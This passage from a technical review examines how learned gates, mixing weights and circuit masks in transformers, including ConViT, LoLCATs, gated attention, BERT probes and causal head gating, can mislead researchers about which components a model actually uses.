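If the gap never exceeds 0.5, the two heads differ by only about 0.01, and α is almost impossible to determine. Larger gaps make the heads easier to tell apart, because sparsemax gives the lower token exactly zero weight and softmax never does. Evidence about α therefore has to come from exact zeros and from how the weights vary over many contexts. α becomes undetermined again when one token takes all the weight. With a gap of 2, this happens for every α from 1.5 to 2, so these values all give the same training loss.

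Correia and colleagues examined several heads whose behavior would be hard to predict from their exponents. One head had an α of 1.05, which is almost softmax, but put 99.5% of its weight on the question mark when the current token was a question word. Another had an α of 1.91 and often spread its weight over two or three tokens that were pieces of the same word. Four heads attended mainly to the previous token. The most consistent of these had an α of 1.91 and the least consistent had 1.18, so heads with the same role can have very different exponents.

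Correia and colleagues also counted how many tokens received any weight, which measures a head's behavior directly, regardless of how α and the scores combine to produce it. Heads tended to be sparse when α was fixed at 1.5, but when α was learned, many attention patterns gave weight to every token. This supports the claim that the model used both sparse and dense attention. A weakness of the count is that a head with 99.5% of its weight on one token still counts as dense if it spreads the rest over all the others.

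Learning the exponents did not clearly improve translation. The learned version scored higher than a fixed α of 1.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, by 1.04 points for English to German and 0.07 for German to English. It scored lower by 0.39 points for Japanese to English and 0.21 for Romanian to English.

### Attending by position or by content

Image models gave rise to a similar experiment. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Its heads can attend to any patch, whereas a convolution looks only at a fixed neighborhood. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, combined the two by giving each head the attention weights

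(1 − g)·softmax(content scores) + g·softmax(position scores), with g = sigmoid(λ)

where λ is a trainable number. They set the position scores so that each head initially looked at one fixed neighbor, as part of a convolution would, and started λ at 1, so g started at about 0.73.

They had also tried adding the two kinds of scores inside a single softmax. The position scores started out so much larger that the content scores had little effect, and the model never learned to use content. This model was ahead of an ordinary vision transformer early in training but later fell behind. Applying softmax to each set of scores separately solves the problem of scale, because each set of weights then sums to 1. It also prevents the network from offsetting a change in g by rescaling one of the branches.

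After 300 passes through ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million labelled photographs, the average g had fallen in all ten gated layers. It was close to zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 kept high values. In a smaller model only the first four layers still used position, and in a larger one the first six did. The low values are unlikely to be optimizer artifacts of the kind seen in Infini-attention, because they are far from the starting value and weight decay would have pulled λ towards 0 and g towards one half.

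d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the gates of the smallest model by forcing g to 1 or 0 after training. The table shows its accuracy in percent, which was 73.1% with the learned gates.

| Layers changed | Position only (g = 1) | Content only (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| First 5 | 35.0 | 53.1 |
| All 10 | 1.3 | 46.8 |

The first three layers depended about equally on both kinds of attention, and the later ones depended much more on content, consistent with the gate values. But extending the content-only setting from five layers to ten reduced performance by another 6.3 points. The change would have had no effect if g had been exactly zero in the added layers, so even small gate values made some difference.

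A head with a low g may still depend on position, because the content scores can use the position information that the model adds to each patch at the input. Heads in ordinary vision transformers, which have no such gate, also became more local during the first few passes through the data. The width of the positional attention is trainable and grew in some heads, so a head with a high g may attend to more than its neighbors.

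The learned gates show how one trained network uses position, but a network with different gates can do almost as well. Freezing every g at 0.5 lowered the accuracy of a larger model only from 82.2% to 82.0%, although training would have moved many of the gates far from 0.5. With a tenth of the training data, accuracy fell further, from 59.7% to 57.4%. When d'Ascoli and colleagues froze the attention in all ten layers at its convolution-like starting point, the model still reached 78.6%, compared with 79.1% for an ordinary vision transformer with the same number of heads.

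### Two attention mechanisms side by side

Softmax attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the length of the text. Linear attention avoids this. Each token has a query vector q, which it uses to search, a key vector k, which other tokens' queries are matched against, and a value vector v, which holds the information it supplies. Linear attention replaces exp(q·k) with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a learned function, and computes

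output = φ(q)ᵀS / φ(q)ᵀn, with S = Σ φ(k)·vᵀ and n = Σ φ(k)

S and n are running totals of fixed size, so the computation per token stays constant. However, such a small summary cannot hold every detail of a long text.

Hybrid conversion reduces the compute needed to run an existing language model. It replaces the softmax attention in each layer with a weighted sum of two branches, linear attention and softmax attention over a short window of recent tokens, then briefly trains the model to adjust. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) reimplemented LoLCATs, a leading hybrid conversion method, with a window of 64 tokens. They fixed the mixing weight at one half so that the output would use both branches equally. They then switched off one branch at a time and measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice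 benchmarks. They also tested a model that the LoLCATs developers had converted.

| Attention in use | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax attention | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| None | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

In Mistral 7B, removing the linear branch made no difference, and the linear branch alone was barely better than no attention. The model had learned not to use the branch even though the branch's mixing weight was one half. A learned weight of one half would have been just as misleading about whether the model used the branch. Llama 3 8B is a partial exception, since removing the linear branch lowered its score by 1.5 points. Most of that drop came from HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible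 continuation of a passage, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 65.1%.

The result for the linear branch alone is weaker evidence against that branch than it appears. During training, the branch handled only tokens outside the window, so it never had to supply information about the most recent 64 tokens. The result for the window alone is better evidence, but many of the questions in these benchmarks are short, so few tokens fall outside the window for the linear branch to handle. Benchmarks with longer texts would better test whether the converted models use the linear branch.

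Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem to the first stage of training, in which LoLCATs adjusts φ until the combined output of the two branches matches the output of the original attention. They tried three targets for this stage on Mistral 7B and then tested the linear branch alone. It scored 35.4 when trained to match the original output in combination with the window branch, 46.9 when trained to match the original attention weights by itself, and 47.2 when trained to match the original output by itself. A likely reason is that the window branch reuses the model's trained softmax attention, so it is already good and leaves little error for the linear branch to correct. Skip connections have a similar early advantage in architecture search.

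They proposed three remedies:

- Train the linear branch alone, and add the window only when the model is in use.
- Train the linear branch alone first, then fine-tune both branches together for a short time. Longer fine-tuning reduced the benefit, and in Llama 3 8B the window alone became steadily better while the combination became worse.
- Switch off the window at random during fine-tuning, for example 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that.

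Benfeghoul and colleagues report that all three remedies recovered more than 95% of the original models' accuracy and outperformed the LoLCATs hybrids. With the third remedy, the window alone did much worse than both branches together, which they take as evidence that the model used linear attention. It did, but the training schedule forced it to, since a model that often has to work without its window will come to depend on the other branch whether or not the task requires it. Training settings can therefore affect how much a model relies on a branch as much as they affect a mixing weight.

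### Linear layers that a model cannot bypass

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that linear attention in two families of hybrid models, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, contributes more alongside softmax attention than the ignored branch might suggest. These models alternate several layers of linear attention with one layer of softmax attention, rather than mixing two branches inside a layer, and they are trained with this design from the beginning.

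Zeng and colleagues gave the models a list of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value that went with one of the keys. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the answer first became available at one softmax layer, which they call the reader. To find out what the linear layers contributed, they set the output of one block of linear layers at a time to zero. The model still answered every question correctly without the block just before the reader, so that block seemed unnecessary when judged by accuracy.

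A different test suggested the opposite. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the block's output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases the model then answered the first prompt's question. The rate was 97% or 98% for two other ways of writing the prompt, and copying the output of any other block had no effect. The block therefore determined which entry the reader looked up.

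To see how, they recomputed the reader's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without the block. Replacing the query sharply reduced the reader's preference for the correct entry, while replacing the keys hardly changed it. So the linear layers build the query, and the softmax layer uses it to find the answer.

Removal failed to show this because later softmax layers compensated. The reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but other layers still retrieved the answer. In smaller models, which have less redundancy, removing the equivalent block cut accuracy to 13% in one case and zero in another. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the function was spread across several blocks. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%, but copying all of their outputs together redirected 98% of the answers.

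The two studies concern different designs, so they do not contradict each other. In a converted model, information can pass through the window and bypass the linear branch. In Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, the linear layers are the only attention between one softmax layer and the next. But Zeng and colleagues show that a branch can influence the output even when removing it does no harm, so copying outputs between prompts would also be a useful test of the converted models. Their evidence comes from one artificial task, so it does not show how much the linear layers contribute when the model processes ordinary text.

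### Gates on the output of attention

The weights in softmax attention sum to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models often put it on the first token, whose value vector is small and so adds little to the output. Researchers call this an attention sink. A gate can also reduce a head's contribution.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compared many such gates in a language model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token. The most effective was a sigmoid gate computed from the current token and applied to the output of attention. It lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, whereas adding a similar number of parameters as extra heads lowered it only to 5.953. The gate also reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

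| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, one per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On each value vector | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| On the output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |

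The paper attributes the improvement to two properties of the gates, one of which is sparsity that depends on the current token. Its evidence is that the best gates were nearly shut most of the time, and that the gate that could not fall below one half gave less than half of the improvement. The low averages are not strong evidence by themselves, because the matrix after the gate can grow to offset a uniformly small gate, so it matters that the gates differ from one input to another.

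The other property is nonlinearity. Without a gate, the matrix that produces the value vectors and the matrix that acts on the head's output combine into a single linear map of limited rank. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions. As evidence, the paper reports that rescaling each head's output to a standard size, which is also nonlinear, lowered perplexity to 5.847 without any gate. This reduction was about two thirds as large as the best gate's.

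Nonlinearity cannot explain the improvement from the gate that is the same for every input, though the paper attributes that improvement to it too. Multiplying by fixed numbers is a linear operation, and the next matrix could absorb those numbers completely, so this gate adds nothing to what the finished model can compute. Its improvement of 0.109 must come from easier training or from variation between runs. Easier training is plausible, since the best gate also nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the loss and allowed higher learning rates. Evidently, a gate can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with which information it lets through.

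### A gate as a hidden sink

A gate on a whole head is mathematically the same thing as a sink. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model with 196 billion parameters from a Chinese AI company, gives the derivation. Let Z be the sum of exp(s_j) over the tokens, where s_j is the score of token j. The attention weight is exp(s_j)/Z, and a gate of sigmoid(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns it into

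exp(s_j) / (Z + e^(−g)·Z)

This is the weight that token j would get if the head could also attend to an extra token that adds e^(−g)·Z to the sum and has a value vector of zero. For example, if Z is 4 and the gate is 0.2, then e^(−g) is 4 and the extra token adds 16. The real tokens together get 4/20 of the weight, which equals the gate's 0.2, and the extra token gets the other 0.8.

A gate that removes the attention sink from the first token may only move it elsewhere. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the average gate of 0.172 for a whole head corresponds to an invisible token that takes about 83% of the weight. In the model without a gate, the first token took 46.7%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because of the effect of scale, but they are not evidence that the gated heads attended more to the other tokens.

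Some models include an explicit sink, with a trained score that is the same for every input. StepFun compared this with head gates in models with 100 billion parameters. The gates averaged 64.4 over six benchmarks, and the sinks averaged 62.5. StepFun attributes the advantage to the gates' ability to adapt to each input, but the comparison does not establish what the gates were adapting to.

### Abstaining and filtering

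Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, distinguishes two functions a gate might serve. One is abstention, where a head that has found nothing relevant adds nothing to the output. The other is filtering, where a head suppresses some of the value vectors it reads because of what they contain, such as interference from unrelated features. A gate on the output can make a head abstain but cannot filter individual values, while a gate on each value vector can do some of both.

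The reason is a short identity. If a_j is the attention weight of token j and g_j is the gate on its value vector, then

Σ a_j·g_j·v_j = G·Σ b_j·v_j, with G = Σ a_j·g_j and b_j = a_j·g_j / G

The new weights b_j also sum to 1. A gate on the values therefore changes how the head divides its attention and also multiplies the whole output by G. For example, if the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the gates are 1, 0.5 and 0, then G is 0.65 and the new weights are about 0.77, 0.23 and 0. If all three gates were 0.65, the output would shrink by the same factor but the weights would not change, and the head would look as if it were partly abstaining.

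To measure abstention and filtering separately, Wang trained small language models with a different mechanism for each. The abstention mechanism was a sink with a trained score and a value of zero, like the explicit sinks just described. The filtering mechanism was a gate computed from each value vector alone. The table shows how much each mechanism lowered the loss, averaged over three seeds. The last column shows how much further the gate lowered the loss in a model that already had the sink.

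| Parameters | Sink alone | Gate alone | Both | Added by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0113 | 0.0221 | 0.0036 (16% of both) |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 0.0133 | 0.0065 (49%) |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0091 | 0.0106 | 0.0054 (51%) |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | not trained | 0.0193 | 0.0089 (46%) |

Wang concludes that the benefit of gating comes almost entirely from abstention in the smallest model, while filtering and abstention contribute equally in the largest. This could explain why earlier studies, which used models of different sizes, explained the success of gates differently. Larger models without a sink mechanism also seem to be better at forming one on their own, so an explicit sink would help them less.

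The percentages depend on the order in which the mechanisms enter the calculation. Wang credits abstention with the part of the benefit that either mechanism could provide. If the gate enters first, it accounts for 51% of the combined benefit at 10 million parameters and 86% at 124 million. The trend towards filtering remains, but the claim that the smallest model hardly benefits from it no longer holds. The result for 350 million parameters is also uncertain, because the amount by which the sink lowered the loss varied widely across the three runs (0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026).

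Other measurements support the distinction itself. In models with at least 50 million parameters, the gates treated the values that a head reads at one moment clearly differently, whereas a gate that only helped heads abstain would treat them all alike. A gate on the values also left the sink on the first token in place, while the explicit sink nearly removed it. The 15-billion-parameter model showed a similar contrast between value gates and output gates.

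Wang also added unrelated content to the quarter of value vectors with the smallest norms. At a moderate dose, this raised the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million parameters by 0.110. With the explicit sink, the loss rose by only 0.021, because the heads gave less of their attention to the corrupted values (20% instead of 36%). A model whose gate depended on the norm of each value gave them 44% of its attention, more than the ordinary model did, but its loss rose by only 0.042. The gate must therefore have been suppressing what the heads read. Larger doses gave the corrupted values norms large enough to pass through the gate, and the model then did worse than one without a gate. These tests used one seed for each design.

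Both mechanisms improved the models and protected them from interference, so neither benefit shows which mechanism a gate uses. Part of the benefit from some gates may have another cause, because rescaling each head's output gave much of the same benefit in the 15-billion-parameter model, and rescaling cannot make a head abstain or filter out individual values.

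## Gates and mixing weights fitted to a finished model

If researchers freeze a finished model and train only the choice parameter, any difference between two runs must come from the fitting. But different values of the parameter may still fit equally well.

For a gate g that multiplies a component's output C, the slope of the loss with respect to g is δ·C, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the gated output. If the loss does not depend on the component, the slope is zero and the gate keeps its starting value. A gate that starts at 1 then stays at 1, like the gate of an essential component.

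Redundant components cause a similar problem. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply some information, and the loss is

k·(1 − g₁)·(1 − g₂)

The slope for g₁ is −k·(1 − g₂), which becomes zero when g₂ reaches 1. If g₁ starts at 0.6 and g₂ at 0.9, training with small steps moves them to about 0.61 and 1. Swapping the starting values swaps the final values, even though the heads are equally useful.

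### Mixing weights for the layers of BERT

An early example concerns BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, wanted to know which of its layers hold which kinds of linguistic information. They froze BERT and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict labels such as a word's part of speech. The probe's input was a weighted sum of all the layers,

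h = γ·Σ s_l·h_l

where h_l is a token's vector at layer l, layer 0 is the embedding before any context, γ is a trainable scale, and the weights s are a softmax over trainable numbers. They summarized the weights s for each task by their center of gravity, Σ l·s_l, which is the average layer that the probe draws on.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the center of gravity was lowest for parts of speech and progressively higher for phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software processed text in roughly this order, which is what the paper's title refers to.

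Tenney and colleagues used a second measure, based on held-out data. They trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, and each later probe could use one more layer than the one before. The gain from layer l is the improvement in score when layer l is added, and the expected layer is the average of l weighted by these gains, leaving out layer 0.

Both measures put the five tasks in the same order, but they locate the information in different layers. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. For named entities, such as people and organizations, the weights were skewed slightly towards high layers, although the expected layer was low. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for many examples and only the difficult ones need later layers.

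The residual stream offers another explanation. Each layer's vector contains what earlier layers added, so if u_l is the update from layer l, the weighted sum is approximately

h₀ + Σ (s_l + s_{l+1} + … + s_L)·u_l

apart from the factor γ, where L is the last layer. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on layers 0, 1 and 2, the embedding enters at full strength, the first update at 0.8 and the second at 0.5. A probe that needs only early updates can still put its weight on a later layer, because that layer includes them. The formula is only approximate for BERT, which rescales the stream after each update.

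For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were almost uniform. Tenney and colleagues take this to mean that BERT has no localized set of features for these tasks. But if the weights started out equal, they would also stay nearly equal when the probe could use any layer equally well.

### Scale, and later replications

The formula applies the weights to raw activations, so it does not control for differences in scale between layers. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured the layers' norms and found them nearly equal in BERT. Scale is therefore unlikely to explain the main pattern in that model, although they warn that even small differences might affect the weights.

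An earlier study found a large mixing weight on XLNet's embedding layer and concluded that the model relied heavily on that layer for coreference. But the layer's norm was far smaller than those of the other layers, and Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weight was large because training had to compensate for this.

They recommend normalizing the layers before mixing them, but for their own comparison they probed each layer separately. They measured how many bits are needed to send the correct labels to someone who has the layer's activations, including the bits needed to convey what the probe learns. Dividing the bits needed without the activations by this total gives a compression score, which is 1 for a useless layer. On grammatical dependencies, XLNet's embedding layer scored lowest of its layers, at 5.0, and layer 6 scored highest, at 14.1. BERT's best was layer 8, at 15.3. The information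 does seem to peak somewhat earlier in XLNet than in BERT, but not in the embedding layer.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, and found roughly the same order of tasks. The weights were similar for two datasets from different genres, so they did not depend much on the text. They also varied smoothly across layers, although the probe has no information about layer order. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that the models add and remove information gradually. However, neighboring layers have similar activations, so their weights receive similar gradients. This would produce a smooth curve even if only the total weight on a group of layers mattered.

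They also warn that the center of gravity may not fall on the layer with the most weight. If a probe puts half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 22, the center is layer 12, which the probe does not use. Even a single task can involve several layers. On the part-of-speech examples that at least one probe got wrong, verbs kept getting easier to identify through more layers than nouns did, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers.

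The evidence therefore supports the rough order of tasks better than any statement about a particular layer. That order describes what a probe can extract, and Tenney and colleagues say this does not show how BERT uses the information.

### Causal head gating

Gates inside the model bear more directly on use, because closing one changes the model's own computation. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of every attention head by a gate between 0 and 1. With the model's weights frozen, they train the gates to minimize

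−Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ·Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first term measures how poorly the gated model predicts the target text y from the prompt x. In the second term, σ⁻¹(G) = ln(G/(1 − G)) is the inverse sigmoid, clipped to keep it bounded. A positive λ pushes every gate towards 1, and a negative λ towards 0.

They first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from that result, they fit the gates twice more, once with a positive λ to get G⁺ and once with a negative λ to get G⁻. The shared start is meant to ensure that the two fits differ only because of λ.

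| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps with the task | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering: harms performance | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: makes little difference | high | low | G⁺·(1 − G⁻) |

One passage in the paper gives the irrelevance score as G⁻·(1 − G⁺), but this product would be high only for a gate that moved against both pushes.

Fitting a gate twice, with a weak push toward higher values in one fit and lower values in the other, tests how well the data constrain it. If the data determine the gate's value, the two fits should roughly agree, whereas a value that moves with each push is only weakly constrained. A single fit could not show this, because an irrelevant head's gate might end up at any value.

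How much the data must constrain a gate depends on λ. Suppose that opening one gate lowers the prediction loss in proportion to its value, by k in total, while the other gates stay fixed. Under a downward push of size λ, and ignoring the clipping, the two slopes balance when

g·(1 − g) = λ/k

The left side is at most 1/4, so the gate can stay open only if k is at least 4λ. With λ = 0.1, a head with k = 1 keeps a gate of about 0.89. If k = 0.3, the gate closes completely and the head counts as irrelevant even though it helps with the task, because "irrelevant" here means that the effect was too small for the chosen penalty.

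Redundancy can produce the same label. If either of two heads is enough on its own, the downward push can close one but not both. The closed head is then labeled irrelevant and the open one facilitating, and another seed may reverse the labels.

### What the gates showed

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, commonsense and mathematics tasks, with ten seeds each. To check the scores, they started from the G⁺ gates and compared the model's predictions when individual heads were fully open and fully closed. Closing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, closing interfering heads made it more likely, and closing irrelevant heads had almost no effect.

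This confirms that the scores predict the effects of ablation. But the other gates stayed at their fitted values, so the test measures each head's role in the gated model, which may differ from its role in the intact model.

Nam and colleagues found further support using an independent method. They identified heads by copying head outputs between pairs of prompts, and these heads had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. They used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head might matter in one fit but not in another.

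The distribution of scores was very similar in all four models. Nam and colleagues report correlations of at least 94.92% between every pair of models, for every task and type of score. The models have different numbers of heads, so these correlations presumably compare the overall distributions rather than matched heads.

Individual gates were much less stable. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads had a facilitating or interfering score of 0.5 or more in at least one of the ten seeds. The table shows the percentage of facilitating heads.

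| Task | Model | In at least one seed | In every seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Llama 3.2 1B | 72.1 | 1.2 |
| Syntax | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 1.4 |
| Commonsense | Llama 3.2 1B | 56.6 | 3.9 |
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3 | 18.7 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.1 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 25.3 |

The two redundant heads show how averages can agree across runs while individual gates differ. Each run classes one head as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, so the distribution stays the same even if the heads swap classes between runs.

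About 26% of heads were facilitating overall on syntax, so by a rough calculation, both columns would show about 26% if roles were fixed. If each run assigned roles at random, about 95% of heads would be facilitating at least once in ten runs, and almost none would be facilitating in every run. The syntax results are closer to random assignment, although 1.2% of heads were facilitating in every run, which is far more than chance would produce. On mathematics, about 53% of heads were facilitating overall, and random assignment would make only 0.2% of heads facilitating in every run. The actual figure was 25 to 38% in these two models, which shows that the data determine many of those gates.

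### Many circuits, or gates that the data do not determine

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The mathematics results support this conclusion. The method can give stable answers there, so the instability on syntax is not just a general failure of the optimizer.

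But because many sets of heads are sufficient, the loss does not determine the gates. We cannot tell from the seeds alone whether the intact model computes its answer by several separate routes, or whether many subsets of heads happen to be enough once training has adjusted the rest. Some of the instability may not involve redundancy, since a small change in the fit could change the class of a head whose effect is close to the threshold set by λ.

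The objective also rewards gate settings that make the model predict the target text better than it originally did. This lets the method find interfering heads, but it also means the fitted gates partly reflect how to improve the model on a task rather than how the model normally performs it.

A variant of the method provides stronger evidence about groups of heads. Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates to preserve performance on one prompt format and destroy it on another. One format contained ten examples of a task, and the other contained an instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates to five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth. In one case, gates meant to suppress instruction following cut accuracy on forming plurals from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only to 92% with examples. Since the gates had not been fitted to that task, the effect was not specific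 to the training prompts. However, the separation was incomplete. With the aims reversed, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21%, although the gates were supposed to preserve it.

### Learned masks for circuits

Gates can also control the connections between components. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that performs a task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) lists three ways to find one: testing connections one at a time, estimating their importance from gradients, or training a mask that keeps some connections and removes the rest.

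*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains one number for each node, which determines whether the node is kept, to minimize a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. This method found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated importance. It also fits a new scale and offset to the model's final outputs, so the pruned model's performance depends partly on parameters that the original model did not have.

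Small size does not make a circuit unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify indirect objects. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. After finding one circuit, Chen and colleagues trained a new mask with an extra penalty,

(1/N)·Σ σ(l_e)

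where the sum runs over the edges (connections) of the first circuit, N is the number of edges in the model, and σ(l_e) is the current probability of keeping edge e. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both scored 100%, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either.

Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The circuits shared twice as many, even though the penalty discouraged overlap.

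Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits with the penalty and 20 without it. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found with the penalty, and only 20 edges appeared in all of those found without it, well under 1% of all the edges used. They see this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge. The 11 shared edges alone also solved the task with over 90% accuracy, and a subset of three scored 86.7%.

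They base their case against a core on further tests. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so no single edge is indispensable. Removing any two, however, cut accuracy to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because the three edges form a single chain from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, so one cut should already break it. When they prohibited all three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but it found sparse, accurate circuits for each of the task's two word orders separately.

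How much the circuits vary depends on what the mask is trained to preserve. Chen and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, another method that trains masks, with one loss that rewarded only the correct answer and another that rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
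| Indirect objects | correct answer | 6.4% | 320 | 98.7% |
| Indirect objects | all probabilities | 34.0% | 499 | 97.0% |
| Code documentation | correct answer | 10.9% | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Code documentation | all probabilities | 34.4% | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the apparent stability under the second loss to its requirement that every probability match, which keeps edges that the task does not need. But the result is also consistent with weak identification, since a more detailed target rules out more masks. Two circuits that choose the right name but assign different probabilities to other words cannot both reproduce the full model's output.

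The choice of what replaces the removed parts also matters. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) distinguishes circuit discovery from pruning for efficiency partly because circuit discovery patches in other activations instead of zeros. Chen and colleagues ran an older method that tests edges one at a time, varying only the order in which it visited the attention heads. Of the edges used in at least one run, 174 of 608 were common to all runs when activations from altered prompts replaced the removed edges, compared with 302 of 6,951 when zeros replaced them.

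Chen and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, several accurate circuits with little overlap must exist. A large model has so many subsets of edges that some of them contribute nearly the same total to the answer, and the small differences between them do not change the model's answer. The argument explains the results well, but it relies on the number of subsets rather than on anything the model learned about the task. Finding many accurate masks is therefore weak evidence that the model has as many mechanisms.

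### Learned alignment maps

A more flexible approach trains a map between a model's activations and an algorithm the model is hypothesized to implement. The algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether adding the ones digits of two numbers produces a carry. In distributed alignment search, an invertible map φ converts an activation vector into new coordinates, some of which should represent the variable. Researchers run the model on a base input and a source input, replace the base's values for those coordinates with the source's, and convert the result back into activations. The intervention succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Training adjusts φ so that as many interventions as possible succeed, while the model stays frozen.

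The original method limited φ to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always give different activations and that each output has some activation that can produce it. An unrestricted map can then use each activation to identify its input, and send that activation to one that gives the required answer.

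Their experiments also tested networks that do not solve the task, which the theorem does not cover. With a nonlinear map, interventions for the indirect-object task succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps worked almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, so their success matched the model's ability more closely.

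Success on new examples does not rule out a meaningless map. The nonlinear maps also worked on held-out sentences, but they failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The choice of map can also affect claims about where variables are located in a network. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, the intermediate variables appeared harder to access in the third layer with linear maps, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

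Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs and another that changes the output. Suppose x is +1 when an addition involves a carry and −1 when it does not. Suppose also that y is normally 0, and that pushing it above 1 raises the model's answer by 10 while pushing it below −1 lowers the answer by 10. The model itself never uses x to set y. Now choose the coordinates

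u = x, v = y − x

and replace u with its value from the source input. Because v stays fixed, converting back gives

new y = x_source − x_base

This is 2 if only the source has a carry, −2 if only the base does, and 0 if they agree. The answer therefore always changes by the right amount, even though only the map connects the carry to the answer.

A rotation is more limited in how it can do this. Swapping a coordinate at angle θ to x moves y by sin θ·cos θ times the difference in x, which is at most half that difference. Here y would move by at most 1 and would not cross the threshold. A general linear map can amplify the movement as much as necessary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also create false connections, but only under stricter conditions.

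Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly. Earlier work using rotations had failed to locate a carry variable in this model. Adding a linear map on two coordinates made the interventions effective, but removing those two dimensions from the model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs the two dimensions, although the researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated for their removal.

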